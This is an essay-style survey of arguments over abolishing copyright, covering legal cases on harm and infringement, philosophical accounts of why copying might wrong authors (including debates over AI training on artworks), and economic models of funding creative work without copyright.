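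### Liability without proof of loss

US law makes the 900 liable along with the hundred. *Trespass-Copyright Parallels and the Harm-Benefit Distinction* (Gordon 2009) compares copyright infringement to trespass to land. A landowner can sue a stranger who walked across her field even if he damaged nothing and honestly believed he had permission. A copyright owner likewise doesn't have to prove that the copying cost her anything. She can win even if the defendant copied unconsciously, as a court found George Harrison had done with an earlier pop song.

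A copyright owner also does not need to prove a loss to collect money. If she registered her work in time, she may choose statutory damages instead of her actual losses and the infringer's profits. The court sets the amount within limits fixed by Congress, which as of August 2026 are $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that he was infringing (Sprigman 2022).

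The limits apply per work, not per copy, so A would receive one award for her single novel. Even at a displacement rate of zero, she could collect at least $750 from B, and up to $150,000 if he acted wilfully. At a rate of 10 per cent, her actual loss would be $1,000.

The law professors Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier in offering this choice, and they document awards they consider arbitrary or excessive. They also explain that it was originally meant to compensate owners whose losses were hard to prove. An abolitionist can't conclude that there was no loss just because the law doesn't require proof of one. But awards so loosely connected to losses are hard to defend as compensation, and a reformer could abolish them without changing the rest of copyright.

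Abolitionists often cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Paul Dowling, a collector of Elvis Presley recordings, and his partner pressed and sold records of unreleased performances, taken from studio outtakes, concerts and television shows. They mailed several hundred packages a week and paid the owners of the songs nothing. Prosecutors charged Dowling with copyright infringement and, under a separate statute, with moving stolen goods across state lines.

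The Court threw out Dowling's convictions on the stolen-goods charges. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that an infringer "does not assume physical control over the copyright" and does not wholly deprive the owner of its use, which is close to the abolitionists' own point. But the Court was deciding how far a criminal statute reached. It accepted that Dowling had infringed the copyrights, and he had not appealed his separate convictions for doing so. It also held that he had invaded a domain that Congress reserved to the owner. The ruling gives abolitionists good grounds for rejecting the word "theft", but it does not support the claim that the songwriters lost nothing.

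*Salinger v. Colting* (2010), a Second Circuit case, concerned a different sort of loss. Fredrik Colting had written *60 Years Later*, a novel about a 76-year-old Holden Caulfield, the hero of J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. Salinger, who had never authorised a sequel, sued to stop the novel's US publication. The trial judge thought Colting's book was unlikely to reduce sales of *Catcher* but might harm the market for an authorised sequel. She blocked publication while the case went on. As courts in that circuit long had, she presumed that a copyright owner who was likely to win would suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right.

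The appeals court set her order aside. Relying on a 2006 Supreme Court decision about patents, it held that judges may no longer presume irreparable harm and that plaintiffs must show it on the facts of their own cases. The judges thought Salinger would probably win, and they added that most owners in his position may in fact suffer irreparable harm, partly because lost sales are so hard to prove. After *Salinger*, an owner in that circuit can still establish infringement without showing any harm, but must show irreparable harm to stop publication before trial.

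### Liability only for foreseeable harm

Bohannan would make harm central to infringement itself through fair use. She argues that copyright originally worked this way. English authors first enforced their statutory rights through a kind of lawsuit that, unlike trespass to land, required proof of injury or financial loss. In the 1841 case that founded American fair use, a biographer of George Washington had copied hundreds of letters from a rival's twelve-volume edition of Washington's writings. Justice Joseph Story praised the biography but reluctantly ruled against it because the copying was likely to damage the rival's sales.

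She defines copyright harm as an unpaid violation of the owner's rights that would probably have affected a reasonable owner's decision to create or distribute the work. Courts would presume harm in the markets that such an owner would have counted on. For less foreseeable uses, the owner would have to prove it. Courts would therefore presume harm from B's downloads, because A wrote the novel to sell copies to readers, but the owner would have to prove harm from the linguist's adverb count.

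The definition avoids the circular reasoning about licence fees because it measures harm by the author's incentives instead of by what she might have charged. Bohannan considers the objection that a shrewd author might count on windfalls from unforeseen uses. She replies that a reasonable person would enjoy such a windfall but would not rely on it when deciding whether to write. I find this persuasive for a novelist, but less so for a large publisher with thousands of titles, which can expect some of them to make money in unexpected ways. Under her rule, a novelist who published in 1995 could hardly claim to have counted on fees for AI training, though someone publishing today has a better claim.

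Bohannan in effect accepts the abolitionists' third step, that the law should not forbid harmless acts. But she thinks some copying does real harm, so she favors narrowing copyright rather than abolishing it.

Shyamkrishna Balganesh, another law professor, would change the infringement claim itself by requiring plaintiffs to prove that the defendant's use was foreseeable. As Gordon describes his reasoning, a $10 price turns away readers who would have paid $3 for a file that costs nothing to supply. In his view, society should accept that loss only where the expected income encouraged the author to write, and no author expects income from a use that nobody could foresee.

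Gordon thinks this points in a useful direction but leaves something out. Landowners also receive windfalls, and trespass law doesn't make them prove that they foresaw a use of their land. Deciding foreseeability case by case might also cost more than it saved, and she says that only extensive empirical research could show whether it would. She also gives reasons to be more lenient about the use of texts than the use of land. One is the familiar point that many people can use a text at once. Another is that a songwriter whose lawyers stop him mid-song to seek permission for a quotation may never finish the song.

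### Goold's five wrongs

Goold thinks judges disagree about harm because they treat infringement as one wrong when it is five. Two of these are consumer copying, which is getting a work without paying for it, and competitor copying, which is using copies to lure away the owner's customers. The other three are publishing expression the owner wanted to keep private, damaging an artist's reputation, and taking creative decisions that belong to the owner.

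His scheme would explain why A's loss can be either $1,000 or $10,000. If B had sold the copies as a rival publisher, the harm would be the customers he took from her. The harm done by the downloaders would be what each would have paid if they had bargained instead of copying. On this view the two figures don't conflict because they measure separate wrongs.

Gordon (2017), in *Copyright Owners' Putative Interests in Privacy, Reputation, and Control*, doubts that the division helps. Goold treats copying by consumers as the central wrong, but the first US copyright statute, in 1790, covered only printing, reprinting, publishing and selling, which ordinary readers could not do on any scale. Making consumer copying central also revives the dispute over whether an unpaid fee counts against a private copier who claims fair use. She finds little support in the case law for protecting privacy or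 creative control through copyright, though she thinks the wrong to reputation is more promising.

She also objects to Goold's example of two lighthouses that take each other's customers, because neither has copied the other. A rival novelist who won over all of A's readers with his own book would owe her nothing, but B is liable because he used her text. Gordon writes that harm is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to establish the causal link that a copyright claim needs. The plaintiff must instead show that the defendant gained something from her work.

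In a footnote she asks why infringement is wrong if it need not cause harm. She says much of it is socially useful and "not morally wrongful in itself", and that the wrong is in disobeying a law that requires people to buy a licence. If she is right, then after copyright was repealed, a reader who copied a book he would never have bought would neither harm nor wrong its author.

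## Ways copying might wrong an author without costing anything

If Gordon is right, only the statute makes it wrong to copy a book one would never have bought. But people can wrong each other without breaking a statute or costing anyone money. The thin man who napped in Katz's bed is an example, and the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein builds a theory on a similar case in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). A stranger lets himself into your house while you are at work, naps in your bed and leaves, and you never find out. On the comparative account he has done you no harm, but he still seems to have wronged you.

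Trespass law, which Gordon compared with copyright, doesn't require damage either. In *Dougherty v. Stepp* (1835), reprinted in the casebook chapter *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man had only surveyed part of another's unfenced land, without marking any trees, and the appeal court still called it a trespass.

Ripstein argues against the harm principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* traces to John Stuart Mill. In its simplest form, the principle holds that the law may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. The abolitionists' third step, that the law should not forbid harmless acts, is much the same idea. Ripstein would replace the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle". In *Authority and Coercion*, he explains the idea of freedom behind it, which he takes from Immanuel Kant. On this view, you are free when nobody else decides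 what purposes your body and belongings serve. Your only complaint against the napper is that he used your bed for his own purpose without asking.

Defenders of the harm principle can reply that the law forbids harmless naps because most intruders do some harm, and because people would feel unsafe if strangers could come and go. That may be a good reason for the law, but it makes your complaint depend on what other intruders do, when the complaint seems to be about this one. Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, accepts that sovereignty explains cases the harm principle can't. He denies that sovereignty can replace the principle, partly because it gives poor protection to people who lack the capacity to run their own lives, and concludes that the criminal law needs both ideas. Even on his view, step 3 is false as it stands.

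### Whether a text is like a bed

An abolitionist can accept all this and still deny that copying is like the nap. Only one person can use the bed at a time, so the napper would have kept you out of it if you had come home early, but a novelist can use her novel however many people are reading it. Kinsella's rule therefore protects your house, even when it is empty, but not her text.

Ripstein's example can't settle this disagreement, which is about whether the words of a novel belong to the novelist. His account explains why it is wrong to use what belongs to someone else, and it applies to the bed because everybody agrees that it is yours.

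Projecting light onto someone's building falls somewhere between using their bed and copying their text. Protesters in New York projected the words "Believe Women" onto a Best Buy store without the owner's consent. According to *Property and Projection*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, two courts have refused to help owners in such cases, because light is intangible and the projections caused the owners no loss. Many people would still think an owner has a fair complaint. But that complaint is about the owner's wall, so it doesn't support an author's complaint about copied words.

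In the example of A and B, B copied the novel from A's laptop. Using her laptop without permission is a wrong of the same kind as the nap, and it would still be wrong if the government repealed copyright. But the 1,000 people who downloaded the novel from B never touched her laptop. To show that they wronged her too, a defender of copyright must explain why the words are hers, or why copying them mistreats her in some other way.

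### Labour

Locke's theory at first seems to fit authors better than farmers. A farmer who fences a field leaves less land for others, whereas a novelist uses words and plots that remain available to everyone. Nobody would have had the book without her work. The French writer Denis Diderot thought that if authors did not own the products of their minds, nobody could own anything.

In "Justifying Intellectual Property" (1989), the philosopher Edwin Hettinger raised two doubts about the idea that authors' work entitles them to control what they make. First, much of a book's value comes from other people, including those who made the language and the genre. Hettinger compared the latest contributor to the last person needed to lift a car, who shouldn't get full credit for lifting it. Second, a person can deserve a reward for her work without deserving control over what she made. A novelist might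 deserve thanks or a fee instead. The price her book can fetch also has little to do with how hard she worked.

Seana Shiffrin's objection, in "Lockean Arguments for Private Intellectual Property" (2001), starts from Locke's premises. Locke supposed that the world originally belonged to everyone in common, and he let people take things out of the common stock because they could not use them otherwise. A man can't eat an apple and leave it for his neighbour. But everyone can make full use of a poem at once, so Locke's reason for private ownership doesn't apply to it. If Shiffrin is right, a consistent Lockean should want most texts to stay in common.

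Hauser (2016), in *Sharing is caring vs. stealing is wrong*, makes a similar argument and adds that labour can't justify rights for authors alone. People also put effort into a text when they interpret it, copy it out by hand or read it slowly and carefully, so if effort creates rights, they should have some too. A defender may answer that only the author's effort brought the text into existence, which seems a real difference. Hauser's point is that this answer relies on something peculiar to creation, rather than on labour in general.

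### Personality and moral rights

Followers of Hegel think copying can wrong an author because people become who they are partly by making things that express them. A novel, for example, may contain its author's convictions and private fears. Hauser accepts this much. He thinks it would be wrong to ask people not to identify with what they create, and he grants that other people's uses of a work can hurt its author.

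Many countries give authors moral rights, which are separate from the right to sell copies. Under the Berne Convention, an author can claim authorship of a work and object to distortions that would damage her honour or reputation, even after she has sold her economic rights. In one Canadian case, an artist who had made an installation of geese for a shopping centre objected when the centre tied ribbons on them for Christmas, though his complaint did not concern sales.

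French law goes further than the Convention and gives great weight to the author's own feelings about an alteration, whatever anyone else thinks of it. The law professor David Simon, in a talk that C4SIF reproduces, asks what could justify this. The best answer he finds is that the altered work clashes with the author's memories of making it. But then an author who has forgotten making a work would lose the right to object, which Simon finds implausible. He concludes that the case for such rights, if there is one, is very narrow.

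Commenting on Simon's talk, Kinsella denies that anyone has a right not to be harmed and says the law should forbid only the unauthorised use of things people own. He argues that something isn't property just because it exists and matters to somebody. He says, for example, that he has an age and a country but owns neither.

Even if one rejects Kinsella's theory, the argument from personality has little to do with copying. The downloaders who read A's novel exactly as she wrote it have distorted nothing. The argument does count against a publisher who mangles the novel in an abridgement or removes her name. It also helps a writer such as Salinger, who never meant strangers to see his letters, because even accurate copies expose him. But A offered her novel to anyone with $10, so she can hardly say that a stranger exposes her by reading it without paying.

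Hauser adds that readers have personalities too. A book may help make someone who he is, and copyright can stop him from sharing or adapting it. Hauser also says that whether an author suffers depends on her attitude, since many people happily license their work for anyone to change. He would rather change authors' attitudes than restrict the public. This argument is too quick, because almost anyone with hurt feelings would mind less if she cared less, and sometimes she is right to care.

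### Speech

In *What's Wrong with Copying?*, Drassinower (2015) treats a work as an act of communication instead of a commodity, and copyright infringement as appropriating someone else's speech. The idea owes a good deal to Kant, who argued in 1785 that an unauthorised publisher speaks to the public in the author's name without her authority. This wrong resembles casting another person's vote, and it doesn't depend on whether the author loses money.

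This view explains some rules that puzzle people who think of copyright as property. Two poets who independently write the same lines have each spoken for themselves, so neither infringes. The linguist who counted the adverbs in A's novel didn't make A say anything to anyone. By the same logic, a training copy that no human reads would presumably not wrong the author, but a chatbot that recited a chapter of Bartz's novel to a customer would pass on her speech without her permission.

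Balganesh also looks for the wrong in the dealings between two people. In a 2012 article on "the wrong of copying", he argued that copyright centres on a duty not to copy another person's original expression, and that the author's exclusive rights follow from that duty. This describes infringement suits well, but an abolitionist can accept the description and still ask why the legislature should create the duty.

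Drassinower's argument that copying makes an author speak against her will is weakest in the ordinary case, where she has already published. Newspapers repeat politicians' words against their will every day, and nobody thinks the papers have taken over the politicians' speech. A defender can say that a newspaper quotes in order to reply, while B reprinted the whole book and added nothing. But B only enlarged the audience for words A had already offered to the public. If she had told him the story in confidence, or had decided against publishing, he would have decided for her whether she spoke at all. The argument therefore supports her right to choose whether to publish better than it supports her right to charge each reader.

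### Free riding

Suppose 500 people buy A's novel, and 900 others, who would never have paid, download it for free. The buyers have funded writing that the downloaders also enjoy. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls, among others, defended a principle of fair play that seems to apply here. It holds that when some people bear the burden of a shared benefit under common rules, those who take the benefit owe their share of the burden. This objection can succeed even if A lost no sales to the downloaders.

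Robert Nozick argued against the principle of fairness with the example of a neighbourhood whose residents take turns running a public entertainment system. A man who has enjoyed listening from his window, he argued, doesn't thereby owe them a day's work. Someone who downloads a novel has a weaker defence than Nozick's listener, because he sought the novel out.

But if he has treated anyone unfairly, it seems to be the 500 buyers more than A, and their complaint is weak, since they got the book they wanted at a price they accepted. People who pay in advance for a book that will be free to everyone don't feel cheated by its later readers. Also, the principle of fair play applies to people who break the rules of an existing scheme. Repeal would remove those rules, so the principle can't settle whether a legislature should have the scheme.

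The objection is stronger against copiers who make money. If a publisher printed an author's novel, sold 10,000 copies to people she could never have reached and paid her nothing, she would be no poorer, but most people would still think he owed her something. That judgment supports a claim to a share of his profit, which is a much weaker right than a right to stop him from copying.

Not every unfairness is the law's business. Some legal philosophers, such as Michael Moore, think the wrongness of an act always gives the state some reason to forbid it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept that privacy and liberty can outweigh that reason. Both would count against policing what people copy at home for their own reading.

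### Justifying copyright to copiers

Arguments about labour, personality and speech begin with the author. In "From Authors to Copiers" (1993), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron proposed starting with the people copyright restrains. He pointed out that authors' rights impose duties on everyone else, including copiers who may simply want to use the songs and characters they grew up with. He argued that anyone who wants to limit their freedom owes them a justification.

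It is hard to justify the restriction to the 900 downloaders on the grounds considered so far. They would have to accept that they must not read a book, even though their reading it leaves nobody worse off, because its author worked hard or put something of herself into it. The incentive argument does better, at least in form, because copiers may get more and better books in return for the restriction. But this makes the restriction a bargain, and copiers owe the author nothing once the bargain stops being a good one.

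Hauser's proposal comes close to meeting Waldron's demand. He would keep only rights that hinder neither authors nor the public and that help at least one of them, and he finds three:

- Attribution. Anyone who uses a work must name its author, if reasonable effort will identify her.
- Non-endorsement. An author can have it clearly stated that she hasn't approved a use or an alteration.
- Profit sharing. An author gets a fair share of the profits from commercial uses. A public body would set the share, so that she couldn't use it to block anyone.

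None of these would last beyond the author's death. Hauser doubts that profit sharing alone would pay authors enough, so he would add voluntary or compulsory contributions.

He calls this a limit on copyright and doesn't mind whether others call the result copyright. It is more radical than most reforms because nobody would need permission to copy, distribute or rewrite anything. A could not stop B from posting her novel, and B would owe her nothing if he made no profit. All her income from those readers would have to come from the alternative scheme.

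Hauser's claim that profit sharing wouldn't hinder the public is also doubtful. A levy on commercial editions will make some of them more expensive and others not worth printing. He says the share should be low enough not to restrict commercial use unduly, and he admits commercial uses are hard to tell from non-commercial ones. The other two rights pass his test more easily, because printing a name and a disclaimer takes little effort.

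### Goetze's charge of labour theft

The illustrator Molly Crabapple told *60 Minutes* that generative AI was "the greatest art heist in history". Bonner (2026), in *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI*, thinks that people who work with AI have to take this accusation seriously. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, accepts that it is literally false, since the artists still have their pictures, but defends a different charge of theft.

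Goetze borrows a comparison from an artist who had joined the protests against AI. The artist likened AI developers to bakers who, instead of buying wheat, send robots into farmers' fields to harvest it without asking. Goetze supports the comparison with Locke's theory of property, arguing that artists come to own their pictures by working on styles, ideas and techniques that anyone may use. On this view, a developer who trains an image generator on those pictures is like a thief who bakes a cake with stolen grain.

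But human artists also learn from one another's pictures, and Goetze doesn't want to call them all thieves. The robbed farmer has also lost his grain, while the artist still has her pictures. Goetze answers by redefining theft. It is wrong because the thief uses something without the consent of the person who has a claim to it, which shows disrespect even if she loses nothing. This view is very close to Ripstein's.

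Anyone who objects on grounds of consent must also explain why an AI company needs permission when an art student doesn't. Goetze says that artists share their work on the understanding that other people will learn from it, but that this understanding didn't cover mass copying to train image generators, so the developers needed explicit permission. Goetze compares them to a social network that targets advertising using news its users meant for their friends, and cites an argument by Kai Spiekermann and colleagues that secretly copying someone's notes is wrong, however much good comes of it.

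Goetze also argues that image generators are unjust because they threaten the incomes of artists, many of whom were already badly off, while the benefits go to large technology companies. Goetze thinks this injustice would persist even if the companies paid royalties, because the systems work so fast and on such a large scale.

If the abolitionists are right that copying a published picture is not wrong in itself, the comparison with grain fails. It depends on Locke, and his reason for private ownership doesn't extend to things that everyone can use at once. Most of the argument from consent fails too. You need my consent to sleep in my bed because I own it, and Goetze's definition of theft likewise requires the victim to already have a claim of ownership.

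The point about shared understandings is partly right, because someone can abuse the terms on which another person showed him something even if she doesn't own it. But pictures on a public website are more like a lecture than like private notes in a drawer. And a use isn't prohibited just because there is no established understanding about it. The first search engines also copied web pages for a purpose that few of the people who wrote them had foreseen. Expectations also change. Artists who post pictures today know that a company may train on them, and it would be strange if that knowledge made the training acceptable.

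Goetze's complaint about distribution still holds if copying does no harm, because it doesn't depend on copying. A generator trained only on out-of-copyright pictures could take the same commissions from the same illustrators. Goetze suggests that a system trained on public-domain or authorised pictures would avoid the ethical faults, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that royalties wouldn't cure the injustice. People who dislike copyright can also make the complaint about distribution. The left-wing critic Clarissou attacks artists for defending their output as private property but accepts that some objections to the way AI fits into systems of exploitation are legitimate. Most of the artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, made no money from their art, yet they often worried about what AI would do to other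 artists' work.

### Complaints that could outlive copyright

Image generators can imitate the Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski, whose name Stable Diffusion users added to their prompts. If someone sold such an imitation as a genuine Rutkowski, the buyer would have a fraud claim even if copyright didn't exist. Kinsella would leave this kind of lie to fraud law.

Fraud law is less useful to an author whose name someone else removes. If B put his own name on A's novel and gave it away, readers would be mistaken about who wrote it but would not have lost any money. A's complaint is that B took the credit. To give her a remedy, a legislature would need to enact something like Hauser's right of attribution. It could do so without giving authors any right to control copying, just as the Berne Convention already lets authors keep their claim to authorship after selling their other rights.

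Goetze recounts how far-right trolls edited Sarah Andersen's popular webcomic to contain racist messages, leaving her to explain to angry readers that the altered strips weren't hers. Copyright gives her one way to object. In many countries she could also bring a defamation claim, arguing that the trolls had damaged her reputation with a lie. Kinsella would abolish defamation law as well as copyright, so she could publicly deny having drawn the strips but could not sue over the damage to her reputation. An abolitionist who kept defamation law could leave her the defamation claim.

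Contract would protect A against a friend who had promised not to pass on her manuscript, but not against strangers who later found it online, because they promised nothing. Disclosure rules might also help. One of the queer artists was glad that contests increasingly ask entrants to tick a box if their work is AI-generated, partly because labels help artists trace violations of their copyright. Repeal would end that use, but a contest could still disqualify an entrant who lied on the form.

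## Economic models of creative work without copyright

If copyright is a bargain, people who give up copying should get books that nobody would otherwise have written. London's printers made this argument as early as 1586, when their guild asked the Star Chamber, a royal court, to renew the exclusive right to print a licensed book. Without it, they warned, "no books at all should be printed". The first printer had to pay the author, so a rival who got the text for free could sell it for less. Lunney (2026), in *Reflections on the Use and Misuse of Economic Analysis in Copyright*, thinks this petition already contains the essential economic case for copyright.

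### What the price has to cover

*An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law* (1989), by the economist William Landes and the judge Richard Posner, gave the argument its standard modern form. It divides the cost of a book into the cost of creating it, F, and the cost of printing and distributing each additional copy, c. F covers the author's time, editing and typesetting, and stays the same however many copies sell. If anyone may copy the book, rivals undercut one another until the price is close to c. Each sale then covers the cost of that copy but contributes nothing to F.

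Suppose author A's novel costs $20,000 to write and edit, and each printed copy costs $2. Of the 6,000 people who want to read it, 1,000 would pay up to $20, 2,000 up to $10, 1,000 up to $6 and 2,000 up to $3. With copyright, A earns the most by charging $10. She sells 3,000 copies, makes $8 on each and has $4,000 left after recovering the $20,000. Without copyright, the price falls to $2, all 6,000 people buy the book, and A loses her $20,000. If she expects this, she may not write it.

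| | Copyright, price $10 | No copyright, A writes anyway | No copyright, A doesn't write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Readers' gain, beyond what they pay | $10,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| A's gain or loss | $4,000 | −$20,000 | $0 |
| Total | $14,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

The $6,000 difference between the first two totals is the loss to the 3,000 readers who would have paid more than a copy costs to make but less than the $10 price. Economists call this deadweight loss. Arnold Plant discussed it in 1934, according to *Utility Copyright and Fair Use after Warhol* (2023).

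On these numbers, copyright gains $14,000 for every such novel that its author would not have written without it, and loses $6,000 for every one that she would have written anyway. It produces a net gain if more than 30 per cent of the novels depend on it. Lunney insists on counting this way because the gains come from one set of books and the losses from another. He thinks Landes and Posner's wording suggests weighing incentives against access for a single work.

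Nobody knows the true percentage, and researchers disagree even about copyright's effect on prices. Lunney estimated that copyright adds five or six dollars to the price of a popular novel in print and more than nine dollars to the price of the e-book. Stan Liebowitz, an economist who defends copyright, reported in an article for the Cato Institute that his estimate for books changed depending on how he weighted different titles.

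Landes and Posner add that publishers have to pay F before they know whether a book will sell. If only one novel in four succeeds, the successful one has to bring in $80,000 to pay for all four. A copier can wait for the reviews and reprint only that one.

### Getting there first

Plant replied to the printers that the first publisher has advantages the law didn't give him. A rival has to get the book, reset the type, print it and ship it to the shops, and until then the first publisher has the market to himself. A can recover her $20,000 without copyright if impatient readers buy 2,500 copies at $10 before the rival edition arrives.

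The first publisher can also threaten to issue a "fighting edition", a cheap printing meant to ruin a copier. Suppose the copier has a small fixed cost of his own, $3,000 for typesetting. If A's publisher cuts its price to $2, the copier makes nothing on each copy and never recovers the $3,000. A copier who expects that loss stays out, and A's publisher can keep charging more than $2.

Stephen Breyer, who later became a Supreme Court justice, developed these points as a young law professor in *The Uneasy Case for Copyright* (1970). He could not conclude that Congress should abolish copyright, but he argued that extending it would be unnecessary and harmful. According to Brauneis (2011), in a symposium introduction of the same title, Breyer started from the premise that restrictions on copying need an important social benefit to justify them. He then collected figures on publishers' costs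 and revenues, which was unusual for a law review article at the time.

Barry Tyerman defended copyright for books in a reply, *The economic rationale for copyright protection for published books* (1971), and Breyer published a rejoinder the following year. An obvious objection to the fighting edition is that the first publisher loses its own profit on the book by issuing one, so a copier may doubt the threat. A publisher with a hundred titles also can't issue fighting editions for all of them.

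Breyer knew that his conclusions depended on the technology. In a footnote, he imagined cheap "cassettes" of text that people would read on their television sets, and he noted that a copier who paid no royalties might then have a large cost advantage. Abramowicz (2011) points out that much of the analysis rests on market conditions of the day, including what a copier paid to warehouse and ship a book.

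Free digital copying removes most of those conditions. A file can be copied perfectly in seconds, so the head start may last less than a day. Copiers have no typesetting costs to recover, so a fighting edition can't deter them, and they may not be trying to make money at all. Being first is still profitable when people want something immediately and soon lose interest, as with a live match or the morning's financial news. Landes and Posner concede this for works they call faddish. They expect that without copyright, publishers would shift towards such works, keep publication dates secret and circulate more material privately under contracts that forbid copying.

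Some people keep paying when a free copy is available. Lunney points out that sales of recorded music fell sharply after file sharing began but never came close to zero. However, some buyers may have paid because file sharing was illegal.

### Selling the first copies

Boldrin and Levine base their view that creators can do without a monopoly on a model in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (2002). In the model, copying is never quite instant or unlimited, so the first copies are scarce and whoever has them can charge a lot.

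Suppose A's printer can produce only 500 copies of her novel in the first month, and everyone who buys one can make four more by the second month at $2 each. The market would then have 2,500 copies, still fewer than the 3,000 people who would pay at least $10, so the new copies sell for $10, provided that readers won't wait another month for the price to drop. Each first-month buyer makes $8 on each of four copies, or $32. Somebody who thinks reading the novel is worth $10 should therefore be willing to pay A $42 for it, because the purchase includes the freedom to copy. She clears $40 on each of 500 copies, or $20,000.

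If each buyer can instead make a hundred copies overnight, there will be 50,000 copies for 6,000 readers by morning. The price will drop to $2, so nobody will pay extra for the chance to resell. A can charge only what people will pay to read the book one day early.

Boldrin and Levine reply that faster copying sells more copies sooner, and that the first seller's return can rise if lower prices attract enough new buyers to increase total spending. But A's novel has only 6,000 possible readers. Once the price falls to $3 they all have a copy, and any further cut only reduces what she earns. The reply may hold for a song that a hundred million people would buy at the right price, but it is much weaker for a history of canal locks, which would gain few readers by being cheaper.

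The Minneapolis Fed's *Was Napster right* reported that the two economists had begun to answer yes to that question and had "caught serious flak" for it. Napster, a file-sharing service, is a hard case for their theory because the theory depends on copies taking time to spread, and Napster's spread about as fast as copies can. Their model shows that some works could recover their costs without copyright, but it can't show whether more than 30 per cent would still depend on it.

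### Why more protection can mean fewer books

Both sides so far have treated F as a fixed sum. Landes and Posner's main contribution was to notice that copyright changes it. Authors borrow characters, situations and plot devices from earlier books, and the more of this borrowing the law forbids, the more a new book costs to write. Its author has to pay for licences, search for older works she might be infringing, or disguise what she took.

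Suppose that without copyright, a novelist could write a book for $18,000 by borrowing freely, but would earn only $12,000 before copies undercut her sales. Ordinary copyright raises her costs to $20,000 and her earnings to $24,000. If copyright also covered stock characters and familiar plots, she might earn $25,000 but spend $27,000 on the book and its licences. She would write it only under ordinary copyright. Kupzok (2013) explains that when protection is weak, strengthening it should raise revenue by more than it raises costs. Past some point, costs rise by more than revenue, and the number of new works falls.

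Landes and Posner infer that authors would want limits on their own rights if they had to choose before writing anything, because every author both borrows from others' work and has work that others borrow from. They also consider practical obstacles to copying, such as the copier's delay and inferior paper, and the salaries and prestige that some authors get from publishing. They find that these don't make a persuasive case for abolishing copyright, though they admit that it may be hard to show that copyright is beneficial on balance.

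Pollock (2007), in *Forever Minus a Day*, builds on Boldrin and Levine's framework. He proves that if some finite level of protection yields the most works, the best level for society is lower. Near that maximum, a small reduction in protection loses hardly any works and gives readers cheaper access to all the others. He also shows that under fairly mild conditions the best level falls as creative work gets cheaper to produce. From data on books and recordings, he estimates that the best copyright term is about fourteen years, the length of the early US term. He notes that an earlier model by Boldrin and Levine gave seven.

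These results support reform more than abolition, since even a seven-year term is still copyright. But they don't refute abolition, because Pollock assumes that a little protection produces more works than none and that welfare peaks at some intermediate level of protection. An abolitionist who denies either assumption has no reason to accept the fourteen-year term. She can also cite Pollock's remark that governments find it extremely difficult to reduce rights once they have granted them. If the real choice is between no copyright and a copyright that keeps growing, Pollock's ideal term isn't an available option.

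### Lunney's doubts

Lunney argues that economists' conclusions about a world without copyright depend on their simplifying assumptions. The usual model assumes that every other market is perfectly competitive. Once economists drop that assumption, he says, theory can't even show that too few books would appear without copyright.

He prefers a model in which people always pick their favourite song, even if they like it only slightly more than the next. A new star then takes over the old one's whole audience and income, though listeners are only slightly better off. The prize far exceeds the social benefit, so too many people try to become stars. On these assumptions, the government should tax hits instead of protecting them.

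In support he cites figures showing how unequal these markets are, such as the top tenth of albums taking 98.5 per cent of sales. This inequality makes copyright an expensive way to help a struggling artist. If a song with 15,000 streams needs one more dollar to be worth making, a rule that pays every stream equally also sends $66,667 to a song with a billion streams, whose singer would have recorded it anyway.

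That calculation assumes that people know beforehand which song will be the hit. Landes and Posner's publisher doesn't know, and the $66,667 helps persuade him to pay for the other three novels. A musician with a one in a thousand chance of a hit may keep going for the same reason. So some of the money that Lunney regards as waste may be encouraging creative work, though certainly not all of it is. Lunney himself says that models are useful only as far as real-world tests support them, and he relies mainly on what happened to music after file sharing, which belongs with the historical evidence.

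Lunney (2019) also argues for copying on more general grounds. *A Natural Right to Copy* compares a world of brilliant people who can't copy with a world of accurate copiers who can't think creatively. In the first, every discovery dies with the person who made it, and there isn't even a common language. In the second, progress comes only from lucky mistakes, but nothing that works is ever lost. Lunney concludes that copying should be the rule and copyright a narrow exception.

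The comparison shows how much everyone owes to imitation, but it has less to do with copyright, which has never covered languages, methods or the wheel. People would still dispute whether A's sentences belong inside the narrow exception. Lunney wants less copyright than there is today but doesn't say that nothing belongs in it.

### Other ways of paying F

Abolitionists usually reply that selling copies was never the only way to pay an author. None of the alternatives depends on a monopoly on copies, and each suits some works much better than others.

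Commissions already pay for a great deal of writing. Lunney mentions legal briefs, advertising jingles and grant-funded scientific research. Clients want the work for their own purposes, so they don't mind free copying, and advertisers welcome it. A's novel has 6,000 readers, none of whom would pay $20,000 for it, so commissions would fund it only if a rich patron took an interest, and the patron might want some control over the story.

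With crowdfunding, an author might ask 2,500 readers to pledge $10 each and return the money if she falls short. But each reader can reason that his pledge matters only if exactly 2,499 others pledge. If the others reach the target without him, he can buy a $2 copy later. Campaigns therefore depend on goodwill or on extras such as signed copies. Both work better for authors who already have admirers, so first novels would do badly.

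Subscriptions partly solve the problem of unpaid copying because subscribers pay for work that doesn't exist yet, which nobody can copy. A reader who stops paying puts the next instalment at risk. This suits newsletters, podcasts and serial fiction, but not a long book that takes six years to write. Subscribers can also still share each instalment with friends who never subscribe.

Live performance can earn money without copyright because a seat in a concert hall is rivalrous even if the song isn't. This model leaves out novelists, studio musicians and composers who don't go on stage, and after repeal a singer could perform somebody else's song without paying. Lunney reports that between 1999 and 2013 concert revenue grew by $2.8 billion while revenue from recordings fell by $13 billion. Concerts therefore didn't replace the lost income, though Lunney doesn't think the loss made music worse.

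Prizes come after the work is done, so A would have to find her $20,000 first and then hope that the judges liked the result. Prizes also reward a few books that experts admire and pass over most of what people read for entertainment. A fund that paid authors by the number of downloads would support more of them, but it might pay for fake downloads.

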